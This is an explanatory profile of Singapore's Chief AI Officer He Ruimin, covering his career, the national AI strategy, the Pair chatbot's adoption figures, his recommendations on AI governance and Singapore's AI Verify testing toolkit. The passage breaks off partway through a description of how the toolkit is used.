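# He Ruimin, Singapore's Chief AI Officer, on AI Governance

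## He Ruimin's career, offices and public record

He Ruimin (何瑞敏, also written Ruimin He; the family name is He) is a Singaporean civil servant and the country's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. He has held the post since at least 2023 and coordinates National AI Strategy 2.0 (NAIS 2.0), Singapore's second national plan for AI, which the government launched in December 2023 and updated in May 2026. He also sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that issued its final report in September 2024. Before becoming Chief AI Officer, he studied electrical engineering and economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commanded two warships, and worked at the trade ministry, the ride-hailing company Grab and a start-up.

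Singapore's ministers decide its AI policy and its regulators enforce the rules. He is neither a minister nor a regulator, so his office is easy to overrate. SCAI's *HE Ruimin* (2023), the biography that accompanied the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, a government-hosted meeting of invited experts), describes his job as leading "a multi-stakeholder effort" towards the country's AI objectives, which includes developing and carrying out the national strategy. Many of those stakeholders are companies and universities that do not answer to him. In Ethos' *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), an interview in a Singapore public service journal, he more modestly called his agency "conveners and enablers". His opinions are therefore most useful on practical matters, such as how a government gets AI into the hands of officers, firms and citizens, and how officials should prepare themselves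 to write rules. They carry less weight on what Singapore will sign or forbid, which the minister decides.

### From MIT to the start-up

The fullest account of his earlier career is on a hotel-industry association's page, HSMAI Asia Pacific's *Dr He Ruimin CEO of Entend.ai*. The page is undated, but it describes him as running a start-up, so it very probably predates his government post. Coursalytics' *Ruimin He*, a profile on a site that resells executive courses, has nearly the same paragraph, plus a list of jobs with years. The two pages should therefore count as one source, since both presumably draw on a biography once supplied by He or by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, where he taught. The years in the Coursalytics list deserve caution, because only those for Grab have any support elsewhere.

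His education is better documented. Official biographies say he has a bachelor's degree in electrical science and engineering and a doctorate in economics, both from MIT. MIT's library holds his dissertation, *Essays on the political economy of development*, which consists of four essays written under James Snyder and Abhijit Banerjee, a development economist who later shared a Nobel prize. Its abstract opens with mutually beneficial deals involving government officials, a subject far from computing. The library record gives his year of birth as 1981. Coursalytics dates both degrees to 2000 to 2004, which would be remarkably quick for a bachelor's degree and a doctorate together and may be a data entry error. A Singapore President's Scholarship and a Singapore Armed Forces Overseas Scholarship paid for his studies.

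According to Coursalytics, He worked at the trade ministry before he commanded ships. He was a research economist and deputy director for foreign economic policy there in 2009 and 2010, while a member of the Administrative Service, the corps of generalists from which Singapore draws its top civil servants. In 2012 and 2013 he commanded RSS Valour, a missile corvette (a small, fast warship). HSMAI Asia Pacific lists two such commands but doesn't name the vessels. In 2013 and 2014 he worked at naval headquarters, where he ran the branch for budgets and force plans and, either afterwards or at the same time, the navy's Strategy Office.

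From 2015 to 2018, He Ruimin was Chief Advisor to the chief executive of Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing and delivery company that operates across Southeast Asia. According to HSMAI Asia Pacific, he led its analytics, economics, transport, growth and strategy teams. According to Coursalytics, he consulted for the Ministry of National Development in 2015 and was an adjunct assistant professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School from 2015 to 2019. He also taught at the Civil Service College and at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan.

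The start-up, Entend.ai, sold software that let people analyse data and automate routine processes by typing instructions in ordinary language. Its clients included hotels, pharmaceutical companies and other start-ups. It also sold to statutory boards, which are legally separate government agencies, so He had sold software to the Singapore state before he helped to run its technology. The company's dates are unclear. Coursalytics does not list it, but names He as chief executive of Cues.sg in 2019, which may be an earlier venture or the same one under another name. The last Coursalytics entry is for 2020, as senior adviser to the Ministry of Communications and Information, which has since been renamed and now runs AI policy. If that is right, He was already advising the ministry some three years before the first dated record of him as Chief AI Officer.

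### Two titles and their dates

When Singapore created the post of Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, it put out a press release. No comparable notice of He's appointment as Chief AI Officer has come to light, so the start date has to come from the places where his titles turn up:

- **4 December 2023.** SCAI's biography has him as Chief AI Officer and Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer, and as director of the conference. This is the earliest dated record of the AI post.
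- **April 2024.** In the Singapore Government Directory's *Government Chief Digital Technology Officers' Office* he appears as deputy to Chan Cheow Hoe, in the Prime Minister's Office.
- **May 2024.** In the Singapore Government Directory's *National AI Group* he is Chief AI Officer in the Ministry of Communications and Information, with Andrea Phua as Senior Director.
- **January 2025.** The author note to the Ethos interview carries both titles, and both posts are now in the same ministry.
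- **26 April 2025.** SCAI's *Ruimin HE* (2025), a biography for the second conference, has only the AI title. He took part that time as a contributor.
- **May 2026.** The Singapore Government Directory's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information* has him as Deputy Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, now under Goh Wei Boon.
- **November 2026.** In the later version of the Singapore Government Directory's *National AI Group* he is "Government Chief AI Officer", and Melanie Huang is Senior Director.

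The May 2026 directory shows that He Ruimin had not given up the deputy post by April 2025. The second conference biography leaves the post out because it is shorter than the first. The November 2026 entry is the best evidence that he still holds the AI post in December 2026, and there is no sign of a successor.

The meaning of "Government" in the newest title is less clear. His brief may have narrowed from AI across the economy to AI inside the public service, or the word may be there to match the style of the Government Chief Digital Technology Officer's title. The second explanation seems more likely, because the directory still lists him at the head of a group whose work also covers industry and research, but that listing is not enough to be sure.

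### Who does what in Singapore's AI policy

Politicians are at the top of Singapore's AI governance structure. On 12 February 2026 the government announced a National AI Council, which Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* describes as an inter-ministerial committee that sets the strategic direction of the AI agenda. Josephine Teo is the responsible minister below the council. According to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour* biography, she leads the government's work on digital development, public communications, cybersecurity and Smart Nation, Singapore's long-running programme for putting technology to public use.

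Teo's ministry took the name Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) on 8 July 2024, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour* page for her deputy, Tan Kiat How. According to a recruitment notice on Careers@Gov, the government's jobs site, the ministry's remit spans "the economy, government, security, and society" and includes the technology and media industries and the public libraries. He Ruimin holds a senior position, but the May 2026 directory lists three ministers of state, three permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants in a ministry) and several deputy secretaries above him.

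The National AI Group, a team inside MDDI, coordinates the strategy across government, industry and research. According to a separate notice on Careers@Gov, the group drives the implementation of NAIS 2.0 with partners in all three. The notice advertises for an officer to write policies and promote AI adoption across the public service. The group has directors for particular fields. In January 2025 Phua was responsible for industry as well as being Senior Director. Bernice Khoo directs research, and her team oversees the national plan for AI research and development, according to *Dr Bernice Khoo*, a biography from NSCC, the national supercomputing centre. The group's job is broad, since the Government of Singapore's May 2026 update to the strategy sets out ten areas of work, including industry, talent, research, computing power, data and a "trusted environment".

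Two agencies do much of the building. One is the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), the state's engineering arm. GovTech (2023) stated that it supplied the chief information officers and technology staff of 60% of government agencies, and that it set technology policy and managed cybersecurity for the whole government. Its AI work has since grown. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reported in June that GovTech was building a register to track who owns each AI agent (a program that decides and acts by itself) and what the agent does.

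He's second title, as deputy to the Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, gives him a formal place in the leadership of government technology as well as in the team that writes the strategy. MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints Government Chief Digital Technology Officer*, the press release on Chan's appointment, states that the officer reports directly to a permanent secretary and strengthens central leadership of the government's technology. Goh, who now holds that post, is also GovTech's chief executive, but being Goh's deputy does not make He responsible for GovTech's projects.

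The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the technology industry. It developed AI Verify, Singapore's open-source toolkit that companies can use to test AI systems against governance principles. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Chen Hui Ong* credits the toolkit's development to Ong, an assistant chief executive of the authority. IMDA also shares responsibility for AI Singapore, the national research programme, with MDDI and the National Research Foundation. The ministry and the foundation announced in MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026) that Christian Wolfrum would lead the programme from July.

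Official descriptions make He responsible for coordinating Singapore's AI initiatives, but others are responsible for most of the individual initiatives.

### The public record

He Ruimin has a national brief, but few of his own words are on the public record. The best source by far is the Ethos interview of January 2025. He and Phua each answer all six questions under their own names, so a careful reader can tell them apart, but it is easy to credit one with the other's words. The phrase about feet and fire in the title is Phua's. So are the story about junior policymakers who worried about regulatory capture (an industry's hold over its own regulator) and the warning that it is dangerous for government to assume it knows best. The boxed examples of AI in use at the end are not attributed to either speaker.

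The interview is limited as evidence, even where the words are certainly his. It was edited for a government publication read by fellow officials, and he appears in it alongside another official. Nobody presses him on failures or costs. When He says "we", it is often impossible to tell whether he is stating his own conviction or his agency's position. The interview is still good evidence of what he wants public officers to do, but weaker evidence of how well that is going.

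He Ruimin spoke about how policymakers should approach AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. The available records are a summary from the conference and a news report, Caixin Global's *Everyone Should Have a Say in Making the Rules for AI* (2024). The full report is for subscribers, but its open paragraphs directly quote two fragments of the speech, which are safe to use as his words. The headline is the newspaper's paraphrase. A digest beneath the article, labelled "AI generated, for reference only", attributes little to him and mixes his remarks with background on Singapore's policy. The conference summary is useful for the outline of his argument but less useful for his wording.

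On 30 May 2024, He Ruimin spoke at a dialogue at a hotel on Sentosa island, hosted by Business China, a Singapore organisation that fosters ties with Chinese business. The other speaker was Lei Ming, chairman of the investment firm Bocean Capital and co-founder of an AI centre at Peking University. Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament since 2011 and a Business China board member, moderated.

The theme was AI's impact on governance from a Singapore perspective. According to the organiser's notice, Business China's *Prominent Business Leaders Dialogue Series*, more than 80 people attended, and the two men shared challenges, government efforts and "key considerations" from different countries, then took questions. The notice attributes no particular opinion to either man. *Prominent Business Leaders Dialogue Series Opening Remarks*, the welcome address by Business China's chief executive, Ho,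 has more substance. It touches on cybercrime, unemployment, the American executive order of October 2023 and Singapore's plan to invest more than $1 billion in AI over five years, but these are Ho's remarks, made before He spoke. The record of the event shows little more than that He discussed AI governance with a business audience.

The public record for 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of institutional sources, namely the second SCAI biography and the directory entries. No interview after January 2025 is nearly as substantial as the one in Ethos.

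He Ruimin's name is also attached to a larger body of text that groups negotiated or drafted. He was a member of the UN advisory body, directed the first Singapore conference and contributed to the second, and his job includes developing the national strategy. He could presumably accept the resulting documents, but outsiders can't tell which sentences he wrote, argued for or merely tolerated. An opinion can be attributed to him when it appears under his name in the interview or in quotation marks in a report of a speech. A paraphrase is partly the work of whoever wrote it, and a collective text should be attributed to the group.

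Ministers' statements need the same care, since He works for them. In September 2026 Teo set out Singapore's position on two rival international projects, China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica, an AI coalition led by the United States, as CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported from parliament. China had invited Singapore to join its organization, and the government would weigh the invitation alongside its other international engagements. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on either project. He may well have advised on Singapore's position, but any advice he gave is not public.

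## Spreading AI use through government and society

NAIS 2.0, the strategy that He Ruimin coordinates, has two goals. "Excellence" means building up a few fields in which Singapore does leading AI work. "Empowerment" means that ordinary people, businesses and communities can use AI with confidence and judgement. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and now prime minister, launched the strategy on 4 December 2023 at the opening dinner of the first Singapore Conference on AI, according to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023). The first strategy, from 2019, focused on specialised uses in chosen sectors, according to Ethos' *AI in the Public Service* (2025), a companion article to He Ruimin's interview.

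### The strategy and its 2026 update

The 2023 plan has fifteen actions for the following three to five years. AGORA's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), an unofficial copy of the text, lists them under ten of what the government calls enablers, in three groups. One group, made up of industry, government and research, is meant to generate AI activity. Another concerns the community and covers talent, workforce capabilities and "placemaking" (a physical site where people working in AI can meet). The third covers computing power, data, a trusted environment and Singapore's standing abroad.

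In the public service, agencies that know a field such as health or education write its AI plans. Agencies that run finance, personnel or service delivery for the whole government look for processes to improve. The centre provides money, shared data, computing power and guidelines. Only one of the fifteen actions, a pool of 15,000 AI practitioners, has a number in its title, so it is hard to say how far the others have succeeded.

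The Singapore government kept the vision and the ten headings in its update of 20 May 2026, but set a new priority under each. The main changes are:

- **AI Missions.** The government will set sector-wide problems in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare, and invite companies to solve them in Singapore. The four sectors made up about 40% of GDP in 2025.
- **"AI bilingual" workers.** These are people who know their own profession well and enough AI to apply it there. The government wants to help 100,000 workers reach that level in three years.
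- **Smaller firms.** A new programme will support 10,000 enterprises over three years in moving from trying AI to running on it.
- **A new name for placemaking.** It is now "ecosystem integration", because the government wants joint projects between institutions as well as a building.

The government's figures show why it worries about uneven gains. Between 2023 and 2024, AI adoption rose from 4.2% to 14.5% among small and medium-sized enterprises and from 44.0% to 62.5% among larger ones. Although the smaller firms' rate more than tripled, the gap between the two groups grew from about 40 percentage points to 48.

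### Why the strategy looks beyond specialists

He Ruimin's account of the strategy in Ethos begins with what Singapore already did well: automated immigration clearance at Changi Airport, university research, and AI at Singapore Airlines and at Grab, his former employer. He wants to spread that skill, so that citizens can use chatbots "with confidence and discernment" and small firms have AI-enabled software for their daily operations. The adoption figures support his view that AI use needed to spread, and the 2026 plan for AI bilingual workers is consistent with that aim.

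He also gives a technical reason for the new strategy. One person with a laptop can build a program that recognises handwriting, but a generative AI application, which produces text or images, depends on specialised chips, global data sets, a company that supplies the language model, and developers who build on it. He concludes that generative AI takes much more coordination.

That is true of making a large model but less so of using one, since cloud companies sell chips and models together, and he himself notes that simple trained models now run on a laptop. A government that buys its models mostly has to coordinate contracts, security clearance and access to data.

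### Automating old work and redesigning it

He Ruimin calls transcription, drafted replies to customers and knowledge management "low-hanging fruits". He also cites a hackathon tool that identifies birds by their chirps for environmental impact assessments. But he thinks the real potential lies in redesigning policies, processes and workflows. He tells companies to imagine how a new competitor would organise itself without their legacy, and he wants government to ask how it would deal with citizens and businesses if it could start afresh.

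A hypothetical agency gets thousands of questions about a confusing grant. It could use AI to draft the answers in half the time, or it could use records it already holds to work out who qualifies and pay them without an application. With the second approach, most of the questions would stop.

His minister makes a similar argument. In the *Foreword* to the same Ethos issue, Teo (2025) recalled that electricity took 30 to 50 years to transform factories after they first adopted it. When she launched the 2026 update, she used Changi's planned fifth terminal as an example, saying that construction is half the job and that Singapore must also rethink how the airport operates, according to Mothership's *'A new terminal alone won't do the job'* (2026). Redesign is therefore close to the ministry's standard position, though it is unclear whether the idea came from He.

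The comparison with a new competitor is weaker for a government than for a company. Unlike a start-up, a ministry cannot choose its customers or hire all its staff from scratch. It has to serve everyone, including people who will never talk to a chatbot, and the law fixes many of its procedures. Imagining a fresh start is a good way to find ideas, but few agencies could actually make one.

Most of the successes published so far are of the simpler kind. According to the 2026 update, the Urban Redevelopment Authority halved the time it takes to draft tender conditions for land sales, and the Land Transport Authority cut the reporting time for a vulnerability assessment from two weeks per system to one day. In GovInsider's *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good*, GovTech's chief technology officer said that staff at government call centres handle 40% more calls with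 AI. That figure measures the effect on a service, which is rarer and more useful than a count of users, but it doesn't show whether callers got what they needed.

Two cases come closer to redesign. The accounting regulator uses AI to scan financial statements and has more than doubled its oversight capacity, which could change what it chooses to check. Chat.Gov.SG, a public chatbot, answers questions in plain language and directs people to the right scheme without their needing to know which agency runs it. The government was still beta testing a chatbot of this kind in August 2026, and the agencies behind it said it would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Chat.Gov.SG makes schemes easier to reach without changing the schemes themselves. He Ruimin's claim that redesign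 would bring larger gains is plausible but still a forecast.

### Why 80% of the ingredients may achieve nothing

Policymakers usually work incrementally, but He Ruimin told Ethos that with AI, "if you do 80%, nothing happens". The benefits come suddenly, once talent, data, computing power and meaningful applications are all in place. Economists call such ingredients complements, because each is worth little without the others.

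A simple example, which is not He Ruimin's own, illustrates the effect. Suppose an AI project needs all four ingredients, and each is ready with the same probability, independently of the others. The share of projects that work is then that probability raised to the fourth power. In this example, an ordinary programme, by contrast, pays off in proportion to the effort.

| Readiness of each ingredient | Payoff of an ordinary programme | AI projects that work |
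|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a single project he is right by definition, since three of the four ingredients produce nothing. Across a whole government, the share of projects that work rises steeply with readiness, but without a sudden jump. At 80% readiness about two projects in five would already work, so "nothing happens" is an exaggeration.

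His advice to start with small experiments is probably compatible with the idea that an incomplete effort yields nothing, as long as "small" means a narrow task with every ingredient present. A pilot for one office can have its developer, its data, its computing power and a real use. A national programme can spend heavily on chips and still lack anyone with a problem to solve.

It also explains why the National AI Group helps projects individually, which he says it does because they lack different things. By January 2025 he thought agencies had the computing power they needed, after a severe shortage six months earlier, but work on government data sets was still going on.

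Officials can use the threshold to excuse any failure, because they can always claim that a project that has produced nothing is at 80%. He Ruimin offers no way to tell a project that is one ingredient short from one that will never work, and a budget office would want to agree in advance on when to stop a project. The government's AI incubator has supported more than 60 proofs of concept. The update describes three that did well but gives no count of those that agencies dropped.

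### Security and where to begin

Public officers have excellent apps at home and restricted computers at work, which He Ruimin acknowledges is frustrating. But he says that building a computer that is connected to the internet, able to do everything and completely secure is "a fundamentally contradictory objective". He still thinks the government should start where it can, by running small experiments early or allowing apps on less secure systems.

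Even an unconnected computer cannot be completely secure, because people lose things and leak things. He Ruimin describes a trade-off, so the useful question is how much risk each kind of work can bear. According to the companion article in Ethos, most government tasks are low-risk, and the government has cut the compliance rules for those. Sensitive material goes into a separate environment. Agency heads have to judge the cases in between for themselves.

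Starting on less secure systems has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. Officers with the most sensitive work wait longest, and people are tempted to paste things they shouldn't into a convenient tool nearby. Engineers have found partial ways round this. Open Government Products, the GovTech division that makes the government's chatbot, Pair, built a version that works by e-mail for devices cut off from the internet. According to the division's quarterly log, 1,100 officers were using it by early 2024. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reported that GovTech and two security-related agencies can also run Google's Gemini models in data centres with no connection to the public internet. An officer there still can't "do everything", so he is right about the contradiction, but it is less of an obstacle to AI than to ordinary web apps because a language model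 can work without the open internet.

### Tinkering, sharing and basic lessons

He Ruimin told Ethos that public officers should tinker more, and that many of them should make it a habit. He seems to mean trying AI tools on their own work without a finished plan. Common tools such as Pair and SmartCompose, which drafts replies to the public, make officers comfortable enough to think about what could come next. He also wants officers to share what they find within the civil service and with other countries. His group runs "AI Wednesdays", weekly meetings where government technologists show their work, and keeps in touch with Singaporeans working in AI abroad through chat groups, talks and mentoring.

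Nurses at KK Women's and Children's Hospital, for example, used Pair to build their own assistant for the ward, where drug doses depend on a child's weight. The assistant is on track for use across a group of hospitals, according to GovInsider's *What happens when you give frontline workers a government AI platform*. The people who knew the problem built the tool, much as He Ruimin hoped. But a wrong answer could hurt a child, so somebody has to test such a tool properly before other wards rely on it.

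Sharing is harder to measure. By May 2026, officers had created more than 31,000 custom bots on AIBots, a separate government platform, or about one for every five of Singapore's 150,000 public officers. Officers are clearly experimenting a lot, but many offices might have built the same bot, such as one for leave policy.

He Ruimin argues that if technology matters, the public service should teach non-engineers the basics, just as it teaches some economics to officers who will never be economists. He wants the non-engineers to start from a well-defined problem, and accepts that the solution may not involve technology.

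The government has since made some progress towards this. In October 2025 it launched a compulsory AI literacy course for all public officers, as MDDI (2025) told parliament. An earlier programme had already given over 90,000 officers an introduction to data and AI by mid-2023, according to Janil Puthucheary (2023), then the minister in charge of GovTech, in *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)*.

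The analogy is limited because chatbots will change much more over the next twenty years than the principles of supply and demand. A course on which buttons to press would soon be useless, though one on what the models get wrong might last. A course also doesn't bring officers and engineers together by itself. In November 2026, Prime Minister Wong still said that policymakers and technologists needed to work together much earlier and more closely, according to CNA's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026).

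### Pair as a test case

He Ruimin uses Pair as his example of starting early. He credits it to "enterprising technologists" at Open Government Products who wanted to put a wrapper around ChatGPT, meaning software that passes a user's text to another company's model. In this case, it did so under security terms that the government had agreed with the supplier. Microsoft and OpenAI helped.

Five people built Pair during the division's January 2023 hackathon, according to the UN Development Programme's article *Pairing with AI for Public Sector Impact in Singapore* (2024). Seven agencies tried it that spring, 5,000 officers joined a wider test, and by September the division had opened it to every public officer. In 2024 the division moved Pair to a newer model from a different company, Anthropic. An advantage of a wrapper like Pair is that engineers can change the underlying model while officers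 keep the same tool.

Pair fits his threshold idea fairly well. The team rented the model and the computing power, and had the talent and an obvious use. It needed little government data, the remaining ingredient, because officers supplied their own text. Pair's quick success is therefore poor evidence that projects that depend on messy official records will go as smoothly.

Officials have published many figures for Pair's use, and the figures count different things. Abdullah's *More Public Officers Using AI Chatbot to Enhance Productivity* (2025) reports, from a speech by Teo, that about 50,000 officers used Pair regularly in May 2025, twice the 2024 number. *Pair Chat* (2025), a directory entry in Civic Tech Field Guide, lists 108,755 total users for the same month. Only the larger figure includes people who tried Pair once and never returned. In June 2026 GovTech said more than half of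 all officers used Pair regularly, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*, the full version of the article in The Star.

| Date | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Registered users | About 4,000 | Puthucheary |
| September 2024 | Users active each week | Over 20,000 | UNDP |
| May 2025 | Regular users | About 50,000 | Abdullah |
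| November 2025 | Officers who have ever used it | About 80% of 150,000 | MDDI |
| May 2026 | Users active each month | Over 73,000 | Singapore government |
| June 2026 | Regular users | More than half of 150,000 | The Straits Times |

Use has clearly spread a long way since 2023, but these rows shouldn't be read as a growth curve. The figure falls from 80% to "more than half" because the first counts people who have tried Pair and the second counts those who keep using it.

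*Pair*, a report card by the makers, Open Government Products, gives a higher monthly figure of 94,559 for the third quarter, very probably of 2026. A year earlier the figure was 78,500, according to *Product Teardown*, a personal web page by mandlcho. The 94,559 figure was 4% lower than the previous quarter's, so growth may be levelling off.

The evidence for He Ruimin's ideas is mixed. Large numbers of officers have become comfortable with a practical AI tool, which is what he wanted from Pair. It is less clear that they have redesigned anything. According to the report card, after some three years of Pair, most officers use AI "only for basic tasks like search and rewriting". He may be right that familiarity is necessary for redesign, but it evidently doesn't lead to redesign quickly.

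The same report card estimates that the product saves 75 minutes per task and 1.51 million hours a month. The team that builds the product made both estimates. The monthly total is about 16 hours per active user, or two working days. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* reports that a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants found an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or roughly nine hours a month. The tools and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that the Singapore estimate may be too high.

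Pair might still be good value. It cost $2.95 million in the quarter, or about 65 cents for each hour supposedly saved. If the true saving were a tenth of the estimate, each hour saved would still cost only $6.50. These figures leave out training and the time officers spend checking the output. There is less evidence on quality. Users rate the chat 4.1 out of 5, and the team tests the models on government tasks such as writing minutes. A trial comparing officers' work with and without Pair would give much stronger evidence, but none seems to have been published.

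### From chatbots to agents

AI agents could help bring about the redesign He Ruimin hopes for, because they can carry out tasks as well as write text. In August 2025 Teo said the public sector was trying them on business licence applications that involve several agencies. An agent that took an application through every agency would change the service more than a chatbot that helps write the covering letter.

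Agents also make the security problem worse, because their mistaken actions may take effect before anyone can review them, unlike mistakes in a draft. Part of GovTech's response is its registry of agents and their owners, which belongs to a set of tools called AI Assistant Desk. Some officers were testing the tools in June 2026, with a wider release planned for later that year. GovTech can add rules, for instance to stop agents from deleting files or e-mailing people outside government, and these still apply when an agency switches to another company's AI tool.

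In 2023 Puthucheary said that officers remained accountable for work they did with AI. The registry lists agents' owners, which makes that principle easier to apply to software that acts by itself. If an agent does damage, GovTech can use the registry to identify its owner, but preventing damage depends on the rules and on officers keeping their agents inside the official tools. The design is GovTech's, and He Ruimin has made no known public comment on it.

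## Four recommendations for AI policymakers

On 5 July 2024, He Ruimin gave AI policymakers four recommendations at a forum on frontier AI (the most capable models) during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He advised them to be humble and consult experts, avoid false choices such as innovation versus regulation, keep up with the technology, and cooperate across borders on interoperable safety testing. The list comes from a two-sentence summary of his speech by Concordia AI (2024), the AI safety organisation that hosted the forum and posted recordings of it on YouTube.

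He also joined a panel on safety testing, where he said Singapore had shared AI Verify, its open-source testing toolkit, with industry. The panel also discussed interoperable testing, but Concordia AI attributes the panel's calls for international cooperation to two other speakers.

Caixin Global quotes He as saying that "Policymakers need to humbly adopt a continual learning mindset" and should "learn from experts from academia and industry". This makes humility and keeping up with the technology nearly the same recommendation. Neither account gives much of his reasoning, so Singapore's own actions are the best guide to what the advice means in practice.

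### Humility and the risk of capture

An official who follows the first recommendation assumes that a draft rule has missed something, consults people who build or study AI, and expects to revise it. Ethos' *Governing AI* (2025), an official account of Singapore's approach, also describes the government as reviewing its rules "in a spirit of humility". The summary of He's speech uses almost the same phrase, so the wording may be the ministry's as much as his own.

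The obvious worry is regulatory capture, because many of the people who know most about AI work for companies that the rules would bind. The developers of AI Verify, for example, consulted Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, among others, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists several of the same technology companies as premier members of the foundation, which IMDA set up to develop the tools. The 2023 toolkit had no pass mark, which would suit companies that wanted to avoid failing. But this isn't proof of capture, because a government that didn't know where to set the mark might also have left it out.

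Avoiding industry would be worse, since officials would know less and companies could still lobby them. A better protection is to consult people whose interests conflict, publish their names and leave the decision to officials. Singapore has named the companies it consulted on AI Verify and published the code, so outsiders can inspect the tests. It is less clear how much it hears from people affected by AI, such as someone a system has wrongly refused a loan, who could tell officials things that a professor or vendor would not. Caixin's reporter paraphrases He as urging policymakers to consult "people from all walks of life", but his direct quotation mentions only academia and industry.

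### Which choices are false?

The choice between innovation and safety is false when some available option gives more of both. Vague rules can hold back a cautious bank without stopping a careless one, so clearer rules might help both innovation and safety. Teo made this argument in July 2025, saying that good governance can take innovation further because developers know which markers to work with (MDDI, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, 2025).

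Some trade-offs are real, though. Other speakers in Shanghai proposed reserving a share of AI research and development for safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, wanted 10%, and Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. With a fixed budget, a laboratory that moved from 10% to one third would have to cut its other research by about a quarter, even if the extra safety work later paid for itself.

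He Ruimin is probably rejecting only the blanket claim that regulation harms innovation. He evidently accepts that some goals conflict, since in his Ethos interview he called a fully connected and completely secure computer a contradiction. His advice is a good reason to look for an option that improves both goals before arguing about how much of one to give up for the other. It doesn't help much once somebody has found a real trade-off.

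### Keeping up with the technology

Singapore's main way of keeping up has been to issue new guidance as the technology changes. It has published three Model AI Governance Frameworks, all voluntary:

- **2019, AI in general.** The Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, published this in January 2019 and revised it a year later. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and systems should be safe or have suitable human intervention. A self-assessment guide, a collection of cases and a guide to redesigning jobs went with it.
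- **2024, generative AI.** This has nine areas, including accountability, data, incident reporting, security and content provenance (ways of showing where a text or image came from).
- **2026, AI agents.** Organisations should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, as MDDI (2026) told parliament in May. They should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can reach.

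The second framework came out in May 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT. That is fairly quick for a government, but companies had to manage without it until then.

A harder problem is that officials can always ask for more time, because nobody ever fully catches up with AI. In February 2026 an MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked whether the government would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI (2026) began its reply by saying that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing". *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) quotes Teo as saying in July that the risks of AI agents were "honestly not completely well understood". Both statements are fair, but they will probably be just as fair in five years, so a government that waited for the science to settle could wait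 indefinitely.

Officials can avoid part of this problem by writing rules about harms. Discrimination in hiring is the same wrong whether a manager or a model picked the candidates, and a rule against it doesn't go out of date with each new model. Technical knowledge matters more for rules on how to test a system or what an agent may do on its own, and He Ruimin's advice is hard to dispute in those cases.

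### Interoperable safety testing

Testing is interoperable when countries test AI in similar enough ways that one can understand and use another's results. Suppose a company in Singapore sends its chatbot 1,000 requests for dangerous information and the chatbot refuses 970. Before a regulator in Tokyo can use that 97%, it has to know which version the company tested, what the requests were, which languages they were in, whether the testers tried to trick the chatbot, and what they counted as a refusal. The two countries need a common way of measuring, but their laws can differ. Japan could require 99%, for example, while Singapore accepted 95%.

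Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the Shanghai forum that evaluators must allow for prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's answers to change with the wording of a question. Two laboratories could therefore score the same model differently. He also called for a "shared vocabulary", so that terms such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) would mean the same thing everywhere.

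Singapore has mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Teo said in 2025 that it had mapped its risk assessment model against the American one. Such mappings show that two frameworks cover the same topics, but not that two laboratories would get the same score. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a trade agency, proposed in April 2026 to standardise the methods for testing generative AI. That would do more than mapping to make scores consistent. Singapore's AI safety institute also runs joint tests with its foreign counterparts. But in July 2025 Teo said that no interoperable standards yet applied worldwide, and that she didn't know when they would.

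A common test could also spread mistakes, because if every country used the same weak test, none of them would notice what it missed. The Shanghai panel agreed that existing safety evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc. A common test can miss local errors too. Few testers in Europe would think to ask the AI Verify Foundation's example, a true-or-false question about whether nasi lemak, a Malay coconut rice dish, is an Indian dish with braised chicken.

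Countries would probably do best to share methods and ways of reporting, and to add their own questions. That should work well for tests of languages and local facts. It will be harder for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, because governments may not want to show each other the questions.

### How AI Verify tests a system

IMDA and the privacy regulator launched AI Verify in May 2022 as an early version for companies to try, and made it open source in June 2023. It combines software tests with a checklist about how a company manages its AI. A company uses it roughly as follows:

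1. It chooses what its report will contain, which determines the tests and checks it has to complete, according to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*.
2. It supplies the model, a set of test data in the form of tables or images, and its answers to the checklist.
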